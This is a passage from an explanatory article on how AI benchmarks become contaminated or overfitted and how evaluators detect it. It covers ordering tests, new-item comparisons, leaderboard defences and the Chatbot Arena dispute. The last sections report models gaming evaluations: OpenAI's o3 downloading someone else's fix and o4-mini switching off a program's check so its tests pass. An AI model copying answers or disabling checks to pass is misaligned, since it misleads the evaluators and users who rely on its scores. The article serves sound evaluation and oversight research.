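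This version of the test needs many shuffles to produce strong evidence. With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the benchmark into consecutive blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 items. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published order. If the model never saw the file, the 50 differences should average about zero, and a t-test shows how surprising the observed average is. This can give a very small *p* with only a few dozen shuffles per block.

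To find out what the test could detect, the researchers trained a small model of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten test sets. Most sets had about 1,000 items, and each set appeared between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with *p* between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with *p* no higher than about 2 in 100 billion. In further runs with one to seven copies, the test began to detect sets reliably at around four copies.

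Failing to detect a test that appears only once in the training data may matter less than it seems. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which one copy of a test barely changed a model's score. But larger models memorise more readily than the small model in that experiment, so a single copy might help them more.

The researchers then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight public benchmarks, along with a control model trained only on medical research papers. Most results gave no sign of contamination. The exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions (*p* = 0.001). They had run nearly 40 tests, so they would expect about two to fall below 0.05 by chance. After correcting for that, they considered the Mistral result borderline.

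MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, was harder to check because the questions in some of its files do not seem to be in arbitrary order. If a file groups similar questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability even if it has never seen the file. The researchers removed the 14 files that the test flagged for models that could not have seen MMLU. Results on the remaining files suggested mild contamination of Llama 2 and Mistral, but after this filtering the researchers no longer considered them proof.

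A benchmark's builders can avoid the problem by shuffling the items before publishing them and recording that they did. The agency with 1,000 items could do this each time it retires a batch. But a batch of 100 items is smaller than any of the planted sets, so the test might have little power until the agency has published several batches.

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) runs the ordering test on both the base version of a model, which has only had the main stage of training, and the version further trained to follow instructions. If only the second version favours the published order, the benchmark probably entered the training data during the later stage, when developers choose their data more deliberately.

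The ordering test cannot detect reworded items, items scattered across many web pages, or a file that the developer shuffled before training. When it does detect exposure, it does not measure how much that exposure raised the score.

### Asking the model to complete an item

A tester who can see only a model's answers can give it the first part of a test item and ask for the rest. Oren and colleagues describe one version in which a second model judges how close the completion is to the original. In another, the tester asks the model to write out examples from a named benchmark.

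Some text is easy to guess, so the tester also needs similar, unpublished items as a control. If a model completes 40 of 200 published items almost word for word but only one of 200 unpublished ones, guessing cannot explain the difference. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are a good part to ask for, because a model cannot work them out by reasoning. It can work out that 12 boxes of 7 make 84, but not that the question's author offered 19, 74 and 96 as the wrong options.

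This method works only if the model has strongly memorised the test items. A model may have learned the solution to an item without being able to recite the question, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce long passages of existing text.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known use of this method so far ended with OpenAI abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. Each task gives the model a description of a bug that programmers have already fixed and the code from before their fix. The model's fix must pass hidden tests, some checking that it repairs the bug and others that it breaks nothing else. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500.

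OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark, so it audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the total) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

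The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned. One task's tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.
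- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

A model can most easily pass such a test if it has already learned the original fix, which is how OpenAI first noticed contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model could learn that from Django's release notes without ever seeing SWE-bench, but the notes wouldn't help it with a new bug.

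OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and original fix, and could change its approach over 15 rounds. Another model rated how much specific information the answers contained. For the strongest cases, a further model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

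All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks. Given a task's number and part of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the original fix, including its exact condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Given only the task's number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers.

These examples are convincing evidence of exposure, because OpenAI printed the models' replies beside the real fixes for readers to compare. They are much weaker evidence of how far contamination raised the scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it doesn't report how much more likely, or how many tasks each model could recite. So nobody can use the audit to correct an old score or to decide which of the three models gained most. OpenAI also has a commercial interest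 in how its competitors' models look, although it reported the same fault in its own model.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of leakage in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Most of these had faulty tests or descriptions, which a check for leakage isn't designed to find.

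### Comparing old items with new ones

Completion prompts reveal whether a model can recite the test. To find out whether exposure raised the score, an evaluator can write new items like the old ones and compare the model's results on both.

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 old items and 84% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

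or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is the six-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3 to 9 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. If memorised answers caused the whole gap, the formula for memorised items gives *m* × (1 − 0.84) = 0.06, so the model would have memorised about 37.5% of the old items.

The new items might be harder, however. One way to check is to give people who have seen neither set a mixture of both, without telling them which items are new. If they do equally well on the old and new items, the two sets are probably similarly difficult, at least for people.

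The evaluator can also test models whose training ended before the old items were published. These models cannot have memorised the old items, so any gap between their scores on the old and new items must come from differences in the items or from chance. Suppose such a model scores 50% on the old items and 49% on the new ones. Subtracting this one-point gap from the suspect model's six-point gap leaves five points. But the older model's scores also have errors, and if all the errors are independent, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 10 points. One older model is too few for a firm conclusion, and several would be better.

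Testing many current models also helps. If the new items are harder, nearly every model should do worse on them. If only some do, the cause is more likely to be how developers trained those models.

### GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI made this comparison in 2024 for GSM8K, which OpenAI had published online in 2021. Scale paid people about $180,000 in total to write and check a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to write new ones with a set number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check. Scale then did a further audit and selected problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers, which left 1,205 in the final set.

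The researchers took unusual care to show that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. They paid 19 people to pick out the one new problem from groups of five. The participants picked correctly 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because the largest version of GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty.

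The first version of the study reported drops of up to 13 percentage points. In the revised results, the largest drop is 8 points:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

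The strongest models of the time did about as well on the new problems as on the old. The researchers suggest that either the companies behind those models were more careful to keep test problems out of the training data, or the models could solve new problems so well that having seen the old ones barely helped them. They favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company probably didn't clean the data for only one model.

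Strong models gain little from memorisation, which also supports the second explanation. A model that can solve 90% of new problems gains only two points from memorising a fifth of the test. With test sets of this size, the margin of error on the gap is slightly more than two points, so the researchers would probably have missed such a gain. The results for the strong models are therefore consistent with either clean training data or considerable contamination.

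The gap also depended on the prompt. When the researchers used example problems from outside GSM8K, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek's mathematics model went from scoring 3.1 points higher on the new problems to 6.4 points lower, and its GSM8K score rose from 19% to 76%. The marking program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, which probably explains most of that rise.

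A gap between a model's scores on old and new items can have causes other than training on the test. The researchers compared each model's gap with the log probability it gave to GSM8K problems and found only a modest correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it gave GSM8K problems a fairly low log probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or chosen among versions by their GSM8K scores. Comparing scores alone cannot separate these causes, and the same is true of the gaps CAISI has reported between public and held-out benchmarks.

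Scale could test closed models only through their developers' APIs, so those companies received the GSM1k questions. Scale held back a few extra problems in case this caused a leak. It also promised to publish the whole set by the end of 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The results describe the models of early 2024, and most current models would solve nearly all the problems in both GSM1k and GSM8K.

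### Reasoning models

Most current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes contamination harder to find. Developers typically train such a model first on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models to test ten detection methods. They added half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions, to the first training step. They measured each detector by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen seen question a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

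The detectors worked fairly well at first. After reinforcement learning on clean problems, they worked much less well, but most of the inflation in the scores remained. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks for a model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of LiRA, the best detector | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Average AUROC of Min-K% and two similar methods | 73.4% | 58.3% |
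| Score of the contaminated model | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Score of a model with clean training throughout | 38.4% | 40.5% |

Contamination therefore raised the score by 8.8 points before reinforcement learning and by 5.0 points after it. The researchers reported a gain of 7.1 points after reinforcement learning, but they compared the final model with an uncontaminated model that had not had reinforcement learning. With a second model, built on Llama 3.1, the gain fell only from 7.4 points to 6.3.

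LiRA did best partly because it assumes the tester has data like the developer's, which outsiders rarely have. The simpler methods fell almost to the level of guessing when reinforcement learning was extended to 156 steps. Wang and colleagues note that this is still far fewer steps than some developers use.

To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time. Further training on clean worked solutions did not hide the traces, so the model was not simply forgetting. The concealment came mainly from clipping, a rule in common reinforcement learning methods that stops any single update from changing the model too much. The simplest detector lost 14 points of AUROC with clipping and only about 2 without it. Their mathematical analysis suggests that clipping lets the model's confidence grow faster on unseen questions than on seen ones, which shrinks the difference in probability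 that detectors rely on.

A second experiment contaminated finished reasoning models as the last step, so that no later training could hide the contamination. The score of one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Most detectors still did little better than guessing. The training had also made the models more confident about unseen questions of the same kind. The detectors also had access only to the questions and answers, while the models had trained on long chains of reasoning that a developer would not publish.

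These were small models, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so the individual figures are noisy. The researchers also contaminated the models deliberately, so the experiments are not evidence of how often developers contaminate theirs. But a developer could conceal contamination without meaning to, because reinforcement learning is already a normal part of building these models. Comparing scores on old and new test items is more promising here, because it measures the score inflation, which survived reinforcement learning.

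### Why a negative result is weak evidence

Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a developer trained a model on a particular test item, and uses the detector that catches 20% of the items a model was trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the detector flags the item, the probability that the model was trained on it rises to 80%. If it does not, the probability falls only to 46%, because the detector misses most of the items a model was trained on.

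A negative result is more informative when the tester can show what the method would have caught. Oren and colleagues had planted test sets in their own model, so they could say that the public models had probably not been trained on most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. That rules out heavy repetition of the published files, but the models could still have been trained on one copy, a reworded set or a translation.

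Combining methods helps only if they fail in different cases. The canary test, the ordering test and membership inference all depend on the model's probabilities, and reinforcement learning may weaken all three at once, although Wang and colleagues did not test the first two. Comparing old items with new ones fails in a different case, when a model can solve nearly everything in both sets. None of these methods would reveal an agent that found the answers online during the test.

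An evaluator who finds no contamination should therefore report how large a leak the checks could have detected, because a buyer learns very little from the negative result alone. For example, the evaluator might report that the ordering test could probably have detected four or more copies of the published file, and that the comparison with 1,000 new items could have detected a gain of about four points.

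## Limiting overfitting when the same test is used many times

Repeated use can make a test less reliable even if no item or answer leaks. Each time an organiser tells a developer a model version's score, the developer learns a little about the hidden answers and can use that to choose or build the next version. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. A search of the training data would not reveal it, because the model never trained on the items.

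Participants can use the scores they receive to score above chance on a hidden test without knowing the subject. As an extreme example, suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits 400 sheets of random answers. By luck, about half score slightly over 50%. The participant keeps those 200 and submits a final sheet with their most common answer to each question. The kept sheets average about 51.3%, but combining their small advantages raises the final score to about 64%. On new questions, the participant would still score about 50%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tried an attack of this kind on a simulated competition and found that ordinary leaderboards quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased.

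Real developers compare many versions of a model, rather than sets of random answers, and keep the one with the highest score. This has a similar but weaker effect.

### How much choosing the best version adds

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each able to solve exactly 70% of new items, and tests them all on 500 items. The standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

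or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The developer can therefore report about 74% for a model that solves 70% of new items. The same calculation for other cases gives these average gains:

| Versions tested | Gain on 500 items (points) | Gain on 5,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
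| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

A longer test helps more than a stricter limit on versions. Using ten times as many items cuts the gain by more than two-thirds, while reducing the number of versions from 200 to 27 cuts it by only about a quarter.

The real effect is usually smaller because all the versions answer the same items. If the 500 items happen to be easy, every version benefits, so only the items on which versions differ can help the developer choose between them. Two unrelated models that each solve 70% of items would disagree on about 210 of the 500, but two versions of one model might disagree on only 42. In that case the best of 27 versions gains about 1.8 points instead of 4.1. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity between versions as a reason why test sets stay useful longer than theory predicts.

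The developer can find out how much of the winner's lead is genuine by testing it once on new items.

### Limits on submissions and the Baidu case

The simplest defence is to limit how often each participant can submit. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle, the competition platform, mainly relied on such limits and also restricted the precision of the scores it released. A limit does more against the random-answer attack than against choosing the best version. With 100 sheets instead of 400, the attack reaches only about 57%.

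Limits on submissions work only if the organiser holds the answers and knows who is submitting. If the answers are public, a developer can run the benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes. Even if they are hidden, a team can get around the limit by opening extra accounts. This happened in 2015 with ImageNet, a contest in which programs named the object in a photograph. Teams could download the test images but had to send their answers to a server, at most twice a week.

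ImageNet's organisers (2015) reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 over five days in March. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it not to submit for 12 months. They were also concerned about later work, because the team could have used the test scores to choose which methods to develop further.

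Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for exceeding the limit but argued, in a reply quoted in dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, that the rule applied to each person and that his paper had five authors. At two submissions a week, one person could have made about 48 over the period and five people about 240, so the total of 200 fits his reading. But the team also made 40 submissions in five days, when five people would have been allowed 10 a week, and it used 30 accounts, more than five people needed.

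Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (AIwire, 2015). With 100,000 test images, one score at that level has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good entries with independent errors would gain about 0.18 points by luck, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Baidu's entries were probably similar to one another, so luck alone is unlikely to account for that much. The scores don't show how much Baidu gained by using test results to guide its research. The organisers described the advantage from selection as "small but potentially significant", which fits these figures.

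### Public and final leaderboards

Kaggle also divides the test set in two. During a competition, participants see their scores on one part, the public leaderboard. Kaggle bases the final ranking on the other part, for which they have received no scores.

Under this arrangement, with 250 items in each part, the developer with 27 versions would get a best public score of about 76% on average. The chosen version would average 70% on the final part, which is its true ability. The final ranking would be noisier, however, because a score on 250 items has a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 2.

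Blum and Hardt point out that holding back part of the test until the end protects only the final ranking. The public ranking can still mislead anyone who reads it during the competition, and participants complained on Kaggle's forums that public scores were too high. The final part is also most reliable the first time its scores are revealed. Kaggle competitions end, but people use language-model benchmarks for years. If developers see their final scores and then submit improved models, the final part becomes a second public part, so the organiser has to replace it regularly or reveal its scores rarely.

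### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, keeps one leaderboard accurate by releasing a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one. The organiser chooses a margin, for example one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
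3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Suppose the published best is 70% and a new version must beat it by a one-point margin to raise it. A version that scores 70.6% gets 70% back. One that scores 71.4% raises the published score to 71%, and a later one at 71.9% gets 71% back because it has not passed 72%. The developer never learns that the third version did better than the second. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many versions the developer submits, so the developer gets little information to exploit.

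The mathematical guarantee covers the worst case, in which the developer uses every response as cleverly as possible. For *k* submissions on *n* items, the Ladder's largest error grows roughly as the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of *k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by ten and the Ladder's by about 1.3.

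This guarantee is weak for a short test. With 1,000 items and 400 submissions, the expression comes to about 18 percentage points before any constant. The method does better in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, using real submissions to a Kaggle competition. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, and its scores stayed close to the truth under their attack.

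The margin also hides small improvements. On a 500-item test, a margin of one standard error would be two points, so a developer who improved a model by one point would not see the gain. Multiple accounts weaken the method as well. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A participant with 30 accounts, as Baidu had, would need about 30 times as many items.

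Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an even stricter version on AI agents that built machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether the new model had beaten its best so far. Across eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 attempts, the margin of error they could guarantee was about 2.4 points for the first model's score, rising to 4.7 points by the seventh improvement. With 500 examples, the same formula gives about 7.6 and 15 points. Developers may therefore lose little by seeing less feedback, but a short test still cannot confirm small gains.

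### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their method, Thresholdout, lets a developer ask about hidden data many times and gives new information only when the developer's own data misled it. It needs two sets drawn from the same source: an open set, which the developer can study freely, and a hidden set, or holdout. For each version of a model:

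1. The program calculates the version's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the score on the open set.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score, again with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the organiser needs new hidden items.

With a threshold of three points, the program reports 74% for a version that scores 74% on the open items and 73% on the hidden ones. The developer already knew the open score, so they learn only that the two scores are close. A version that scores 82% on the open items and 74% on the hidden ones has overfit to the open items, and the program might report 73.6%, which is the hidden score with a little noise added. The noise stops the developer from working out, by changing one answer at a time, which hidden items the model got right.

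Unlike the Ladder, this method gives a usable estimate for every version, including those that are worse than the best. Its limit depends on how often the developer overfits to the open set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that it can handle a number of bad guesses proportional to the square of the number of hidden items, though constants in the formulas can make the practical number far smaller. The open and hidden sets must also be equally hard. Otherwise, every query shows a gap and uses up some of the budget.

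### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Another defence is to publish every submission's score, which lets readers allow for selection but doesn't prevent it. If they can see 27 scores that average 70% and a winner at 74%, they can guess that part of the lead is luck. Publishing every score also gives developers more information than the Ladder would, so an organiser who wants to limit this could withhold the full list until it retires the test items.

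The best-documented dispute over unpublished submissions concerns LMArena, a voting website first called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena. The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from Chatbot Arena. It found that the site let companies test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate image leaderboard, and Google tested 10. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. It discloses that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, which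 competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer can gain by submitting several versions of a model to Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also includes a simulation but reports its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

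Companies also get data from private tests, because they see the questions that visitors ask their models. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received under 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

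Arena rejected much of this. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that the site had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so gains there need not carry over to human votes. It also said the two identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen, and that it did not separate real differences between versions from luck. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 identical versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage then fades as visitors cast new votes.

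Arena is probably right that the simulation overstates the effect of luck, but its own figure may be too low for shorter tests. Cohere's two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 such copies would average roughly 22 points too high until new votes came in, enough to pass several models where ratings are close together.

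New votes don't correct two other advantages. A company that tests 27 versions can pick the one that voters really do prefer, so the ranking partly measures how many versions each company tried. Arena replies that a benchmark should help companies find their best models, which is a fair defence of private testing but not of leaving readers unaware of it. A company can also customise a model to please voters. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, quoted Arena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised in this way. More votes from the same kind of visitor would have confirmed that version's rating. In a later post, Willison wrote that Arena's reply did not address the cherry-picking, the issue he found most interesting.

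In its reply, Arena proposed to mark ratings as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. LMArena's policy of September 2025 went further and marked any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The researchers had made five recommendations, and the policy that Arena published on 30 April 2026 meets some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
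|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private versions | No. Companies receive private results and may withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private versions | No number given, only the site's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models in equal shares | Lists reasons for retiring a model but sets no shares |
| Show models to voters on a fair basis | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
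| List every retired model | Yes |

The 2026 policy also addresses the Llama problem. A company that gets a rating for a model just before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, or suppress the result. Readers still can't see how many versions a company tried before the one on the leaderboard.

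### Evidence that reuse does little harm

All this would predict that machine-learning researchers, who reuse the same tests for years, have been fooling themselves. Several large studies found otherwise.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% on the new pictures, but newer models, whose developers had had the most time to learn from old scores, lost less than older ones. The researchers repeated the work on ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell again, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If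 researchers had mostly been overfitting to the old test, their gains should have shrunk on the new pictures. Accuracy more likely fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

Kaggle competitions offer another way to check for overfitting, because their final leaderboards use data that gave participants no feedback. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public scores predicted the final rankings remarkably well, even with thousands of teams in one contest.

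In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks. In each run they tried 30 hyperparameter settings, such as the learning rate, and compared choosing by the test set with choosing by separate data. Using the test set gave a real advantage on every benchmark, but on CIFAR-10 the advantage was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods chose the same settings. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

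They conclude that researchers should report such tuning openly. That is sensible when everyone tunes in the same way. But as they acknowledge, a model tuned on the test has an advantage over one that was not, and a buyer comparing two companies can't assume that both used the test equally.

### Whether language-model benchmarks are as safe

Test size is one reason for doubt. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items, enough that chance affects scores little. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and each hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120. For a model that can solve half the items, the standard error is half a percentage point with 10,000 items and about 4.6 points with 120. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, too, the advantage relative to ordinary variation was largest on the language tasks, which had far fewer examples than CIFAR-10.

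The older studies also covered models that were not trained on the test answers. Language models may have been trained on them, and the comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k suggested that some smaller models were.

A newer objection is that language-model benchmarks report many scores, for mathematics, coding, safety and so on, which users weigh differently, whereas ImageNet had one main score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this removes a protection. A common explanation for the ImageNet result is that researchers responded only to clear new records, in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. With ten criteria there are many kinds of record, so many more submissions reveal something about the test. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of items needed for a reliable leaderboard rises only with the logarithm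 of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed and small, but with the square root of the number of submissions if the number of criteria grows with that logarithm.

They then attacked four real benchmarks using stored results. Each submission was a router, a rule that sent every question to one of two existing models at random. Under one kind of feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. Under the other, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. The attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote, like the random answer sheets. They counted how often the result ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones:

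| Benchmark | Scores by task | Overall score only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

No router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. The attack made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks, more than an organiser should accept from one company. But if a benchmark is public, a developer can run that many tests on its own computers. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether ordinary development, without any attempt to exploit the test, leads to the same problem. They propose a version of the Ladder for several criteria, which stores a new result only if it beats the earlier ones by a margin under some weighting of the scores. Requiring a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% with overall scores,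 but only to 66.8% with scores by task.

Bertran and colleagues found both the reassuring and the worrying pattern in AI research agents. To explain why ordinary research overfits so little, they had one agent search for a good model using validation scores, then had a second agent rebuild it from a summary of at most 32 tokens. The second agent largely matched the first one's results without ever seeing the validation data. A summary that short can name little more than a design and a few settings, so it can't encode the peculiarities of one test.

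When agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Rebuilding from a short summary removed this advantage, which exposed the overfitting. The check flagged every overfitted checkpoint and passed 91% of the rest. An organiser could ask a developer for such a rebuild, but retraining a leading language model would cost far too much, so the check suits small models and changes to prompts or settings.

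## Stopping AI agents from finding the answers during the test

Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds the answers while taking the test. Restricting feedback limits what developers can learn about a hidden test, but it does not prevent solution contamination, and neither does using items newer than the model. Suppose a model's training ended in January, programmers fixed a bug in April, and a tester turned that bug into a benchmark item in June. The model cannot have memorised the fix, but if it takes the test with internet access, it can download the repaired program and copy the fix.

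### Copying an answer and fooling the scoring program

Two cases from CAISI's runs of SWE-bench Verified show different ways to pass without doing the task. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a later version of the code it was supposed to fix and read someone else's fix, which is solution contamination. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program whose internal check failed when certain entries overlapped. It switched off the check instead of dealing with the overlap, and the program then passed its tests. This is grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap between what the tester wants and what the scoring program can detect.

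A copied repair usually works, so better scoring would not have caught o3's copying. The tester had to block its access to the later code. Cutting off the internet would have made no difference to o4-mini, which needed only the files it already had.

CAISI calls both behaviours cheating but makes no claim about what the model intended or understood. NIST explains that a solution can spoil a measurement by violating the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that uses a loophole.

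### CAISI's review of its own transcripts

In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in transcripts that the centre had already collected for other purposes. There were too many to read by hand, so CAISI built a tool that passes each transcript to three language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer receives the transcript, its score, the intended solution and a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The reviewer reports any cheating it detects, the messages where it occurred and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and its staff checked every successful case.

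| Benchmark | What models did | Type | Share of all runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
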